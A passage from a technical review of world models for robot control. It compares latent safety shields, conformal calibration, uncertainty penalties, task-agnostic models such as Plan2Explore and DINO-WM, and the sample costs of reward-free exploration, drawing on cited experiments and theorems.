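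In the rice experiment, they kept the model and set a new threshold from held-out examples, a method called *conformal calibration*. They recorded the model's predicted spill probability for 50 real spills and picked a threshold that about 12% of these probabilities fell below. If future spills resemble those 50, roughly 12% will get past the shield. The camera-only model gave real spills such low probabilities that its threshold had to be 2%, compared with 24% for the model with touch. Both shields then allowed 14% of pours from a full bottle. From an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the camera-only shield allowed 18% of pours and the one with touch allowed 60%. Calibration made the camera-only model about as safe as the one with touch, but only by blocking most harmless pours.

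### One latent state for two situations

Little information about temperature reaches a camera-only model, but a model can also discard information that does reach it. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) steered a ball through a U-shaped maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. The world model was trained to predict its own next latent state and to infer actions from latent states, with no loss term for reconstructing the image.

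They then simulated 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The model gave both scenes in a pair almost the same latent state. The typical distance between them was about 0.001% of the distance between different pairs, and the classifier never distinguished them. The block was in the training data throughout, so the error comes from the loss. TD-MPC2's consistency loss has the same weakness.

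Mootz and colleagues also wanted to measure how many safe actions a shield must block because of such mixing. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and define the *overlap* as the share of safe actions in the data whose cell also contains an unsafe one.

Suppose the data contain 100 safe actions. Sixty are in a cell with no unsafe actions, 30 share a cell with one unsafe action, and 10 share a cell with eight. The overlap, meaning the share of safe actions in cells that also contain unsafe ones, is 40%. A shield that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe action must block both mixed cells, including their 40 safe actions. It can allow the other 60, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that such a shield can block.

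Overlap depends on cell size, because a single hazard rules out everything else in its cell. The maze model's overlap was 96–97% with 100 clusters of latent states and 84–86% with 200. Overlap is therefore useful for comparing models at the same cell size, but it doesn't predict how often a real shield will intervene, because a trained classifier can separate actions within a cell unless their latent states are identical.

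They used this measure to compare three ways to use the safety labels: training a classifier on the frozen world model, adding the labels to the world model's own loss, and training a separate small encoder on the labels alone, which leaves the planner's model unchanged. They calibrated all three shields to let about 2% of hazards through.

| Where the safety labels go | Overlap | Scene pairs told apart | Collisions with the block let through | Safe actions blocked | Goals reached |
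|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the frozen model | 96–97% | 0% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| World model's own loss | 94–96% | 10% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 86% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

Without a shield, the planner also reached 72% of reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall and 11% in contact with the block. The shield with the separate encoder cut these rates to 6% and 1%. The other two shields had even fewer wall contacts, largely because they kept braking. They left the ball short of its goal, without a collision, in 61% and 68% of episodes.

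The column on collisions with the block shows a risk of adding a rule to an existing model. The frozen model's shield met its calibration target, missing only 1.8% of all hazards, but it missed 15.3% of the collisions that the block caused. Conformal calibration controls the average miss rate over all hazards. Most hazards in this maze involve walls, which the model represents well enough, so the average stays low even though the shield does badly on the block, which the latent state leaves out.

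The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the labels were placed, because the separate encoder also had a different architecture and an extra training target, the braking time. Mootz and colleagues trained the other two models once each and tried only one weight for the safety labels in the joint loss, so a larger weight might have helped. The same small classifier, given the exact position of everything in the maze, blocked 25.9% of safe actions, more than it did with the separate encoder. Evidently the number of blocked actions depends both on whether the information is present and on how easily a classifier can use it. These results all come from one maze and one world model.

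A separate encoder reads the original observation, so it can recover information the world model dropped, such as the block, but not information the sensors never recorded, such as the temperature of the wax.

### Constraints given as images

Even when the latent state contains everything needed, each new rule requires a new classifier and a new calculation of *V*. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training one shield for many rules. The owner specifies the rule at run time with a picture of what must not happen.

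They replace the classifier with a similarity measure. A small network, the *projector*, maps each latent state to a vector, and ℓ becomes minus the cosine similarity between the current state's vector and the forbidden image's vector. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and lower when they diverge.) Conformal calibration sets the similarity threshold above which a state counts as a failure. During training, they repeatedly draw a random image from the world model's data, treat it as forbidden, and train *V* and the safety policy with that image as an extra input. Training therefore covers many possible rules before the owner chooses one.

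The world models were again general, trained without failure labels. One was a Dreamer model of a simulated car, and the other predicted DINOv2 features for a robot arm sweeping sweets across a table. Across 50 forbidden positions for the car, the flexible shield classified states as safe or unsafe with a balanced accuracy of 94% (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states). A shield trained for one fixed position reached 97% on that position. The flexible shield's safety policy kept the car safe from 92% of safe starting points, compared with 91% for the fixed shield, so the two performed about equally well overall.

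The shield classified 48% of unsafe states as safe when it used raw latent similarity, compared with 8% when it used the projector. Distances in a general model's latent space reflect everything in the image, most of which is irrelevant to the rule.

But Agrawal and colleagues trained the projector to compare positions, so it dropped the car's heading. When they also gave *V* and the safety policy the projected state instead of the full latent state, the share of starting points from which the car stayed safe fell from 92% to 50%, because heading determines whether the car can still turn away. As with value equivalence, compressing the state for one purpose removed information needed for another. They solved this by using the projector only to measure similarity.

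On the table, a person swept sweets towards a region marked in a photo. The researchers report that over 30 sweeps, the sweets came closer to the region than allowed less than 2% of the time. Three shields, each trained separately for one fixed region, did worse because the region in a photo could lie between two of theirs. A single flexible shield recognised an intermediate region that all three fixed ones missed.

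"Any" constraint still overstates what the method can handle, because the forbidden image must resemble images in the world model's training data and the projector needs detailed labels. In both tests those labels measured position, so the experiments show that an owner can move a forbidden region, but not that an owner can forbid something new. A picture of an overheated pan would probably be of little use here, for the reasons the wax experiment showed.

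### When the model's predictions are wrong

So far the shields have mostly relied on the model's predictions being right wherever they check. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, show how a shield can fail when the predictions are wrong. They trained a model of a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden areas. When they used the model to simulate driving into that area, the car's predicted position jumped to a safe place elsewhere. A value function trained on such predictions learns that the area is safe.

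Their system, UNISafe, treats unfamiliar predictions as failures. It trains several small networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

$$u = H\Bigl(\tfrac1K\sum_k \hat f_k\Bigr)-\tfrac1K\sum_k H(\hat f_k)$$

Here *f̂*ₖ is the distribution predicted by network *k*. The first term is the uncertainty of the pooled predictions, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual networks. If two networks both give a coin toss 50–50 odds, the pooled prediction and each individual one are uncertain by one bit, so *u* = 0, because the uncertainty is ordinary chance. If one network is certain of heads and the other of tails, the pooled prediction is uncertain by one bit and the individual ones by none, so *u* = 1. This kind of disagreement is a sign of missing data. The shield then replaces ℓ(*z*) with the smaller of ℓ(*z*) and κ(ε − *u*), where κ is a scaling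 constant. A state therefore counts as a failure if the classifier labels it one or if *u* exceeds a calibrated threshold ε.

In a simulated task, a robot had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. It failed in 41% of 1,000 runs without a shield, 30% with an ordinary latent shield, and 20% with UNISafe. UNISafe intervened on 38% of steps, compared with 7% for the ordinary shield, and left 8% of runs unfinished, compared with 1%. When the researchers measured all uncertainty, including chance, failures fell to 18%, but 28% of runs were left unfinished.

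Disagreement can be low even when all the networks are wrong. Seo and colleagues note that the model doesn't necessarily predict familiar transitions correctly. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) demonstrated the problem with a patch of floor that made a simulated car move 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The networks' predictions stayed similar, so UNISafe didn't react and the car crashed. The car also crashed with a different shield, ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold by checking the value function for internal consistency. That check failed because a value function trained in a wrong model can still be perfectly consistent.

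Cao and Bansal compare predictions with what actually happens. At every step, their shield measures the distance between the latent state the model predicted and the one the encoder infers from the new image. It uses recent distances to choose a radius *q*, then evaluates the proposed action by the worst value within that radius of the predicted state:

$$\bar V(\hat z)=\min_{\|z-\hat z\|\le q} V(z)$$

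If the model has been accurate lately, *q* is small and the shield behaves almost as usual. If it has been inaccurate, the shield becomes more cautious. The radius is a quantile of the recorded errors, and a rule called adaptive conformal inference adjusts which quantile is used. The target is for the error to exceed the radius on 20% of steps, so α starts at 0.2. Each time the error exceeds the radius, α falls by 0.04, which makes the next radius larger. Each time it doesn't, α rises by 0.01. These changes balance when the error exceeds the radius on one step in five.

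These world models were also Dreamer models. In the hardware test, a robot arm had to tip a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed 20 failed and 20 successful attempts with each of four shields under each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. Under normal conditions, all four shields rescued many failed attempts. When the arm threw the tomato forcefully, UNISafe and the new shield still rescued many, but the ordinary shield and ACoFi rescued almost none. When the camera images were delayed by ten steps, the new shield rescued twice as many attempts as the best of the others.

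In a simulated test with a vase on the way to a shelf, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate when the researchers altered the timing or delayed the images, but it often stalled the arm. Cao and Bansal argue that an unfinished task matters less than a broken vase. Under these changes, their own method finished more tasks than UNISafe but broke more vases.

The formal guarantee for the adaptive shield is weak. By the theorem, with the simulation settings, there is a 95% probability that the prediction error exceeds the radius on at most 0.2 + 0.1 + 17/*T* of the steps in a run of *T* steps. For 100 steps, that limit is 47%. The theorem limits errors in the latent state and does not directly limit collisions. The radius also grows only after the model makes prediction errors, which may be too late for a fast hazard.

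Both methods look for errors in latent states, so neither can detect a feature that the encoder leaves out. If the latent state doesn't include the block in the maze, the predicted and observed states can match perfectly while the ball rolls towards the block. An uncertainty check mainly addresses gaps in coverage, and a separate safety encoder addresses errors in the loss. A developer who doesn't know which problem a model has would need both.

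### Knowing the cost from the start, or learning it later

A decision-aware model can handle a constraint well if its developer knows the cost before training. In SPOWL, Latyshev and colleagues train the model to predict cost, which encourages the encoder to keep whatever information the cost depends on. The planner keeps only candidate plans with predicted reward no lower, and predicted cost no higher, than the averages for plans suggested by the agent's policy. If the chosen plan doesn't beat the policy's action on both estimates, the agent takes the policy's action instead.

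This arrangement ties the model to one cost and one agent. SPOWL estimates long-run cost assuming its own policy continues, whereas the shield's *V* assumes the robot does everything possible to stay safe, so *V* remains meaningful when the owner replaces the controller. SPOWL also handles a wet-floor rule added after training no better than other decision-aware models do.

A shield's performance can depend on how it estimates safety as well as on the world model. Nakamura and colleagues tested a second shield on the block-lifting task. It used the same world model and classifier as their own shield but estimated the discounted risk of a violation, as constrained reinforcement learning usually does. At a risk threshold of 0.1, blocks fell in 28% of runs and the robot failed to finish 4%. At 0.05, blocks fell in 22% of runs and the robot failed to finish 70%. Their own shield did better than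 the second shield at either threshold, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one task with 50 runs per setting.

The remaining option is to fine-tune the world model on new data when the rule arrives. This is the natural remedy for the M&M's, since the model could learn how stiff bags move from recordings of them. But the recordings would have to include spills, which someone would have to cause. Nakamura and colleagues kept their model frozen partly for this reason, whereas earlier systems kept updating the model and safety policy through further, possibly unsafe, interaction with the real environment. Seo and colleagues suggest using the model's uncertainty to decide which new data to collect, but leave this for future work.

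Fine-tuning on safety labels is less certain to work when the latent state lacks a feature. Joint training in the maze used safety labels from the start, but the world model still distinguished only 10% of the scene pairs. Fine-tuning a finished model would start from an encoder that has already dropped the block. Adding infrared targets to the wax model worked better, perhaps because an infrared image contains much more information about temperature than a safe-or-unsafe label.

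Fine-tuning also invalidates the calibration. The guarantee that Mootz and colleagues prove requires the encoder and classifier to be fixed before anyone collects the calibration hazards, so each update needs a new set. The set must contain at least 49 hazards to limit misses to 2%, and at least 999 to limit them to 0.1%. The hazards must also resemble those the shield will meet in use, but in the maze they came from random actions, and a planner proposes quite different ones. Cao and Bansal point out that once a shield starts overriding actions, the robot makes recovery movements that the calibration data may not contain. The data may then no longer justify the threshold.

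## Do likelihood-trained general models hold up better?

A likelihood loss rewards a model to some extent for representing the wet floor, the block in the maze and the routes that nobody uses today, as long as they appear in the data. Several groups have therefore trained a general model without a task and chosen the task later, often with success. But they mostly compared their model with other general models, or with agents that have no world model, so their results are stronger evidence about the value of varied data than about the choice of loss.

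### Exploring first and choosing the task later

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, ran an early test with an agent called Plan2Explore. The agent controls a simulated body, sees only camera images and at first receives no reward. It trains a Dreamer world model on its own experience and looks for new experience that would improve the model. To find it, five small networks each predict the features of the next image, and the agent's exploration reward is the variance of their predictions:

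$$D(s,a)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\bigl(\mu_k(s,a)-\bar\mu(s,a)\bigr)^2$$

Here μₖ is the prediction of network *k*, and μ̄ is the average over all *K* = 5. If the networks predict 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for some feature, *D* is 2.5. If they all predict 3, *D* is 0. Like UNISafe's measure of disagreement, *D* falls as data accumulate, even if outcomes depend on chance. The agent plans inside its world model to reach situations where the networks disagree, whereas earlier methods rewarded novelty only after the agent had found it.

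When exploration ends, the researchers supply a reward function. The agent uses it to label the stored experience, learns to predict the reward from latent states, and trains a policy entirely on imagined trajectories. In the zero-shot test, it does not practice the task in the environment. Sekar and colleagues used 20 control tasks, with three random seeds each. They compared Plan2Explore with Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout training, and with three agents that explored without that reward, one of them by acting at random. Plan2Explore did better than the earlier exploration methods and almost matched Dreamer.

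All the agents used the same kind of model, of the same size, with the same reconstruction loss, so the differences between the exploring agents come from the coverage of the data each collected. The comparison with Dreamer doesn't isolate the effect of coverage, because Dreamer collected its data while pursuing the task and its model also learned from the reward. The experiments included no MuZero-style model and no new safety rule, and each new task was a new reward for a body the agent already knew. Free exploration is also hard to repeat on a real robot. In the game Jenga, Seo and colleagues note, most of the ways the tower can fall never appear in the data, and a robot could record them all only through unlimited unsafe exploration.

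### What the prediction target contributes

A later experiment with Dreamer comes closer to varying the loss. In DreamerV3, the latent state is shaped by training signals from reconstructing the observation and from predicting rewards and values. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), Hafner and colleagues blocked each signal in turn and found that the agent depended mainly on reconstruction. So a useful latent state can be learned mostly from a signal unrelated to the task. The experiment doesn't test reuse, though, because they scored each agent on the task it had trained on. Each agent also collected its own data, so changing the loss also changed the data coverage.

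DINO-WM goes further and leaves out rewards altogether. Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, argue that a model trained alongside a policy is accurate only where that policy goes, so they trained theirs on trajectories recorded in advance. They kept the pretrained image network DINOv2 frozen as the encoder and trained a transition model to predict the features of the next frame with a squared-error loss, a form of likelihood training. To set a task, the owner supplies a picture of the desired result. The planner then searches for the actions that minimise

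$$\lVert \hat z_T - z_g\rVert^2$$

where ẑ_T is the predicted latent state at the end of the plan and *z_g* is the encoding of the goal picture. The same model can therefore pursue any goal that someone can photograph, without a reward function or demonstrations by an expert.

Zhou and colleagues tested DINO-WM on six groups of tasks, including mazes, pushing a block, and gathering loose particles into a square. On the hardest tasks, its success rate at reaching arbitrary goals was on average 45% better than earlier methods'. Those methods included IRIS and DreamerV3, world models that learn their features by reconstructing images and normally learn to predict rewards too. But DINO-WM also had a different architecture and an encoder pretrained on a huge number of other images, so the gain can't be credited to the absence of a reward term. Zhou and colleagues attribute much of it to the pretrained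 features, which they expect to reduce the need for data from each task.

DINO-WM does include one experiment that changes only the loss, and planning got worse when the transition model was also trained to reconstruct the image. Reconstruction helped in DreamerV3, but there it trains a different part of the model. Dreamer's encoder starts untrained and learns what is in the image through reconstruction. DINO-WM's encoder is already trained and frozen, so the extra term can't add anything to the latent state and only gives the transition model another objective to fit.

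A picture is also a crude way to state a task, because the distance to the goal depends on everything in the image, including things the owner doesn't care about. If the photo of the robot's dock shows a trolley, a plan scores better for ending with a trolley there. Agrawal and colleagues had the same problem when raw latent similarity misclassified nearly half of the unsafe states.

### New combinations, layouts and tasks

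More recent work lets the owner state the task in words. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) combines a video-generating world model with a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. The vision-language model proposes a goal for the gripper, such as a point above a mug. A controller turns the goal into actions, and the world model generates a video of the predicted result. If the video shows the gripper hitting the rim of a basket, the vision-language model raises the goal. The system then generates a video for each of a few nearby positions and executes the best one. The vision-language model's judgement of the videos serves as the reward function.

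They tested three kinds of change in simulation. In the compositional tests, the robot had to do two familiar tasks in a row, such as putting two different mugs on two plates. In the layout tests, they moved the objects. The novel tasks were stacking cubes and placing a can, and the robot had no expert demonstrations of either. They also tested can placement on a real arm. They compared the system with π0.5, a general-purpose robot policy trained by imitation, and with a version of their own planner that executes its proposals without first predicting their outcomes.

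| Setting | Imitation (π0.5) | Planner without world model | Planner with world model | Data for the world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two jobs in a row | 9.6% | 42% | 72% | 30 demonstrations of each single job and 70 noisy replays |
| New layout | 1.7% | 37.7% | 82% | 5 demonstrations per task in the old layout and 10 noisy replays |
| Novel task, simulated | 10% | 40% | 78% | 50 exploratory trajectories |
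| Novel task, real arm | 0% | 10% | 65% | 10 failed attempts |

The first two settings are zero-shot in the sense that the world model had not seen the combined tasks or the new layouts. The novel tasks are not zero-shot, because the model trained on data from the target environment. That data was easy to collect, however, because even failed attempts are useful. A failed attempt at placing a can is a poor example to imitate, but it still records how the can, the gripper and the basket move. The simulated π0.5 score in the table was measured after π0.5 had trained on the same 50 trajectories.

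The imitation policy's failures are failures of coverage. It succeeded on 95.8% of the single jobs, but in most of the combined tasks it finished the first job and then stalled, because no demonstration showed the move from the end of one job to the start of the next. A planner can construct that move. Zhang, Huang and Du also prove a theorem that explains part of the advantage. Suppose several tasks share the same dynamics and the learner has *K* training episodes in total. A planner that explores, learns the dynamics and knows each task's reward has an error that shrinks roughly as 1/√K on every task, however many tasks there are. For any imitation learner, there is a set of tasks on which the average error is at least of the order of

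$$\min\left\{H,\; \frac{H\,|S|\,|C|}{K}\right\}$$

where *H* is the length of an episode, |S| the number of states and |C| the number of tasks. With 100 states and 10,000 episodes, going from 10 tasks to 100 raises this bound from a tenth of *H* to the whole of *H*, the worst possible. Every transition that the planner records is informative about all the tasks, while a demonstration only shows what to do in its own. The planner's guarantee pays off only when there are many tasks, and it disappears if the planner has to learn each reward separately.

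The experiment and the theorem both compare having a world model with not having one. Neither includes a decision-aware model, so they can't show that a general loss transfers better. They also don't vary the size of the model. The format of the action input clearly did matter. The researchers give the model its future actions as drawings of the robot's skeleton. When they used joint positions as numbers instead, with the same data and video model, the predicted videos of unfamiliar tasks were much less accurate.

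### Better predictions, same plans

If a general model is trained to predict accurately, a more accurate one should presumably lead to better plans. In *Learning from World Feedback*, Wang (2026) tested this on a simulated robot that must cross a ten-metre square among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot measures distances with 32 lidar beams and can't observe the obstacles' speeds directly. Wang trained four models on the same 200 episodes. One corrects a physics formula with a learned term, one is learned entirely from data, one is a latent model like Dreamer's, and one is an ensemble of three corrected-physics models. The same planner used each model to score 50 candidate action sequences, ten steps ahead.

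| Model | Prediction error, ten steps ahead | Average reward | Runs ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent model | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Physics with correction | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Learned entirely | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

The latent model's error was half that of the entirely learned model, but the two models' plans were about equally good. An equivalence test, which looks for evidence that two averages are close, put the three single models within one reward unit of each other. That is a wide margin, about a quarter of the usual range of rewards. The abstract describes all four models as equivalent, but the ensemble's plans were clearly worse, although it predicted better than two of the other models.

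Neither data volume nor model size explains the pattern. When Wang increased the training data for the entirely learned model from 25 episodes to 400, its error fell from 3.42 to 1.01, but collisions fell only from 16% to 14%. The equivalence also held when the latent model was shrunk and the learned one enlarged to remove differences in size.

Wang's explanation is that a planner only needs the right order. Suppose two routes really cost 3 and 4. A model that predicts 8 and 9 has a mean squared error of 25 and still picks the cheaper route. A model that predicts 4 and 3 has an error of 1 and picks the wrong one. In general, the error on a set of candidate plans splits into a shared part μ and a part ẽ that differs from plan to plan:

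$$\text{MSE} = \mu^2 + \mathbb{E}\bigl[\tilde e^{\,2}\bigr]$$

Only the second term can change the order of the candidates. Facts that the sensors miss tend to distort all the candidates in the same way, so they mostly add to the first term. Wang checked this on a simulated pendulum with a hidden amount of friction, and the first term was larger in every pair of states tested. The latent model's error was about an eighth of the learned model's, but their average returns were close, at −187 and −190. This is the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described, and the shared error explains it. A lower likelihood loss is therefore weak evidence about how well a model will serve a new task.

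### A penalty for uncertainty

Developers often use a model's uncertainty as a stand-in for danger, since that requires no label for harm. Wang tested this by adding a penalty to the planner's cost,

$$C(\tau)=d_{\text{goal}}(\tau)+\lambda\,\mathcal R(\tau)$$

where *d*_goal is the distance from the goal at the end of the imagined path τ, 𝓡 is a measure of risk, and λ is its weight. One version of 𝓡 was the model's uncertainty, meaning the disagreement between its predictions. The others were the distance to the nearest obstacle, the time until an obstacle comes within 0.4 metres, and the output of a small network trained on about 50,000 recorded steps to predict collisions. The world model and the planner stayed the same. The table shows the percentage of 200 runs that ended in a collision.

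| Weight λ | Model uncertainty | Collision predictor | Time to collision | Distance to obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 30% | 16% | 12% | 4% |
| 5 | 34% | 14% | 11% | 1% |

Penalising uncertainty made the robot crash more often. Across about 50,000 visited states, the correlation between uncertainty and closeness to an obstacle was only 0.11, and beside moving obstacles it was slightly negative. Once the lidar has detected an obstacle, its motion is easy to predict, so the model's uncertainty is low near it. Uncertainty is highest in open space, where the model has little data. According to Wang, the penalty therefore drives the robot from open space into narrow corridors.

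This is limited evidence, because it comes from one workshop paper that studied one regime in a simulated arena. The increase from 26% to 34% is 16 extra collisions in 200 runs. Wang reports a significance test for the gap between uncertainty and the collision predictor, but none for that increase. Wang limits the claim to settings where the robot can't observe everything and the cost changes abruptly, and says that uncertainty penalties behave more sensibly elsewhere. The limits of the claim aren't entirely clear, because the pendulum has no abrupt costs and still showed a large gap between prediction error and performance.

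Other researchers have used uncertainty estimates successfully. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) reports that uncertainty estimates made learning from recorded data work on real robots. *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement between small networks to guide exploration and discard unreliable imagined trajectories. Its method outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks, including the driving simulator CARLA. *Biased Dreams* (Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) notes that ensemble uncertainty has worked well for models of a robot's joint positions and speeds, but reports limitations in latent models such as Dreamer's.

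These findings are compatible because disagreement indicates whether the model is likely to be wrong, not whether an obstacle is near. A developer can use it to decide where to explore or which imagined trajectories to drop. UNISafe also had a failure classifier, whereas Wang's planner had only disagreement.

The experiment also gives some support to general models. With a collision penalty based on a direct measure of distance, the collision rate fell from 26% to 1% without any retraining of the world model. The planner could calculate the penalty from the positions the model already predicted. The penalty was also easy to measure, since a collision is by definition a distance of almost zero and distance therefore identified collisions perfectly. The collision predictor needed only labels and a small separate network, much like the separate safety encoder that worked best in the maze of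 Mootz and colleagues. The failure came from the choice of risk signal, and a decision-aware model with the same penalty might have failed in the same way.

### Accurate next steps, wrong map

A general model can also predict almost every next step correctly and still fail when something small changes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxi journeys, with no map. The models nearly always proposed legal turns, but they often predicted different options after two routes that ended at the same junction, when the options should have been the same. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the models' predictions, it contained streets that don't exist. Forcing a model off its chosen route, as a closed road would, made many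 of its journeys fail.

The loss didn't reward these models for ignoring the streets, and their error on ordinary journeys was close to zero. Gaps in the training data explain much of the failure. Data from efficient routes rarely include what happens after a wrong turn, and the models trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better. The robot whose data all come from well-planned deliveries has the same gap in its data as the taxi model.

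A latent model can also lose information over an imagined rollout. In *The Posterior–Prior Epistemic Gap*, Kwon, Delavari and Nam trained a latent model in CARLA, then fitted a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts from the latent state whether an obstacle is present. The probe's AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for a perfect classifier) was 0.85 on latent states that the encoder inferred from real observations. On imagined states it fell steadily, to 0.71 after 15 steps. The encoder had kept at least some information about the obstacle, and the transition model gradually lost it. This case study used a single random seed, and it can't show whether a poor training loss or too little data caused the decline. Some of the decline may even be correct, because traffic 15 steps ahead is less certain than traffic in view. Still, a planner that checks only imagined states would have less and less warning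 of the obstacle.

### Has any experiment changed only the loss?

None of these experiments changes only the loss and then tests the resulting models on a new policy, a new task and a new constraint. Plan2Explore varies the data, DINO-WM varies the encoder and much else, and World Action Planner varies whether there is a world model at all. Vafa and colleagues vary the training routes, and all four of Wang's models are general.

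In a side experiment on the original task, Wang changed the loss to penalize the model for putting two candidate plans in the wrong order. The first attempt took the correct order from the model's own predictions, and the model learned to predict the same outcome for every action. The second took the order from the real environment. Prediction error rose from 0.037 to 0.315, and the model's preferred action still differed from the truly best one 94% of the time. Wang concludes that hidden variables caused the wrong rankings and that no loss can fix this. A decision-aware loss may therefore fail even where it should have the advantage, but this evidence comes from two attempts in one environment, with no change of task afterwards.

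Experiments that directly compare the two kinds of loss have changed only some of the other conditions. Sharma and colleagues changed only the reward, in models that were deliberately too small. Lee, Jin and Lee came closest to a clean comparison by varying the loss while keeping the data and the linear predictor fixed. Neither kind of loss did better after every change. But their problems have no policy that collects data, so they leave out the conditions under which MuZero's model went wrong.

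## What does a reusable model cost, and can it keep the benefits of task focus?

We can calculate some of the extra data that generality requires without an experiment that changes only the loss. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020) did this in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* for environments small enough to list every state. Their agent first explores for a number of episodes, recording states and actions but receiving no reward. It then plans without further access to the environment. It receives a reward function, possibly one chosen to be as difficult as possible, and must find a policy whose return is within ε of the best.

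### The price in data

Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions and *H* the number of steps in an episode, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. An agent that knows its one reward from the start needs on the order of SAH²/ε² episodes. Jin and colleagues prove that if the reward comes later, no method can manage with fewer than the order of

$$\frac{S^2AH^2}{\epsilon^2}$$

which is *S* times as many.

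With 20 states, 4 actions, episodes of 10 steps and ε = 1 (a tenth of the largest possible return), the agent with a known reward needs about 20 × 4 × 100 = 8,000 episodes, and the agent without one needs about 160,000. Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms, so the ratio is more informative than either number. The larger data set can be reused for any number of rewards. By these formulas, collecting fresh data for each reward takes fewer episodes if the reward changes two or three times, but exploring once takes fewer if it changes more than 20 times.

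The extra factor of *S* comes from having to estimate the whole distribution over next states. With one known reward, the agent mainly has to estimate the average value of the next state for each state and action, which is also what a value-aware loss targets. Without a reward, it needs the whole distribution, and estimating *S* probabilities to the same total accuracy takes about *S* times as many samples.

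An owner who can list the possible rewards has a middle course that takes fewer episodes than preparing for any reward. *A Simple Reward-free Approach to Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Miryoosefi and Jin, 2021) points to later algorithms that handle *N* rewards, fixed in advance, in a number of episodes that grows as log(*N*)·*SA*/ε², leaving aside the horizon. For 1,000 rewards, the logarithm is about 7. The extra factor of *S* applies only when the owner can't list the rewards in advance.

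Jin and colleagues also give a method that comes close to the lower bound. For each state and time step, they define a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and run an ordinary single-reward algorithm on it. The resulting policies together reach every state that can be reached reasonably often, and each policy acts at random once it reaches its target state. The agent then runs policies drawn from this collection, counts the transitions to estimate their probabilities, and passes the estimates to any standard planner.

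The number of episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², which matches the lower bound except in its dependence on *H*. In the example, this comes to 160 million. The theorem also has a term S⁴AH⁷/ε, which counts as lower-order because it grows more slowly as ε shrinks. In the example, that term is 6.4 trillion, so the theorem is not a practical guide to how many episodes an experiment needs.

The method ignores states that are very hard to reach. In the example, these are states that no policy reaches with a probability above ε/(2SH²), or 1 in 4,000. Skipping them hardly affects the return, but a safety rule may be about exactly these states. An owner who wants to keep the chance of a fall down the stairs below 1 in 10,000 needs an ε of about 0.0001, which by the same formula multiplies the number of episodes by 100 million.

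### Constraints that arrive after exploration

A cost is just another signal, so data collected without a reward can support constraints too. Miryoosefi and Jin treat the reward and the costs as *d* separate signals. From the recorded data, a planner can find a nearly optimal policy for any weighted sum of them. Their algorithm then searches for the right weights:

1. Plan the best policy for the current weights.
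2. Run that policy for one episode and record how much of each signal it collects.
3. Increase the penalty on any signal that is over its limit, and relax the penalty on any that is under.
4. Repeat many times. The final policy picks one of the policies found along the way at random at the start of each episode.

Suppose the delivery robot has a fast route that earns 10 per trip and crosses a wet floor 0.3 times per trip on average, and a careful route that earns 7 and never does. The limit is 0.1 crossings per trip. While the penalty per crossing is low, the planner picks the fast route, the crossings exceed the limit, and the penalty rises. Once it passes 10, the fast route scores less than 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 7, so the planner switches to the careful route and the penalty falls again. The search settles around a penalty of 10, with the fast route on one trip in three. The mixture earns (10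 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8 and has 0.1 crossings per trip. (The steps above only find a policy that meets given targets. To find the best reward, the full method sets a target for the reward as well, and halves the range of possible targets until it has found the highest one that the robot can reach.)

The number of samples grows as

$$\frac{\min\{d,S\}\;H^4SA}{\epsilon^2}$$

so an owner with two rules pays for two. The price stops rising at *d* = *S*, where its dependence on states and actions becomes S²A, the same as for an unknown reward. Letcher and colleagues found a similar threshold for identifying an environment from its rewards.

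This result is weaker than a shield in some ways. The limit applies to the average over trips, so on one trip in three the robot still crosses wet floors at the full rate of 0.3. The algorithm also allows the average to exceed the limit by up to ε. It runs each candidate policy once in the real building, including candidates that break the rule. Someone also has to label the recorded transitions with the new cost, which is impossible if the record doesn't show whether the floor was wet.

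### Exploring without breaking a rule

An agent that tries to reach every state will also reach unsafe ones, such as having fallen down the stairs. In *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) add a safety constraint to the exploration phase. They assume the agent starts with a baseline policy that is safe by some margin, such as a set of hand-written driving rules, because an agent that knows nothing can't avoid all violations.

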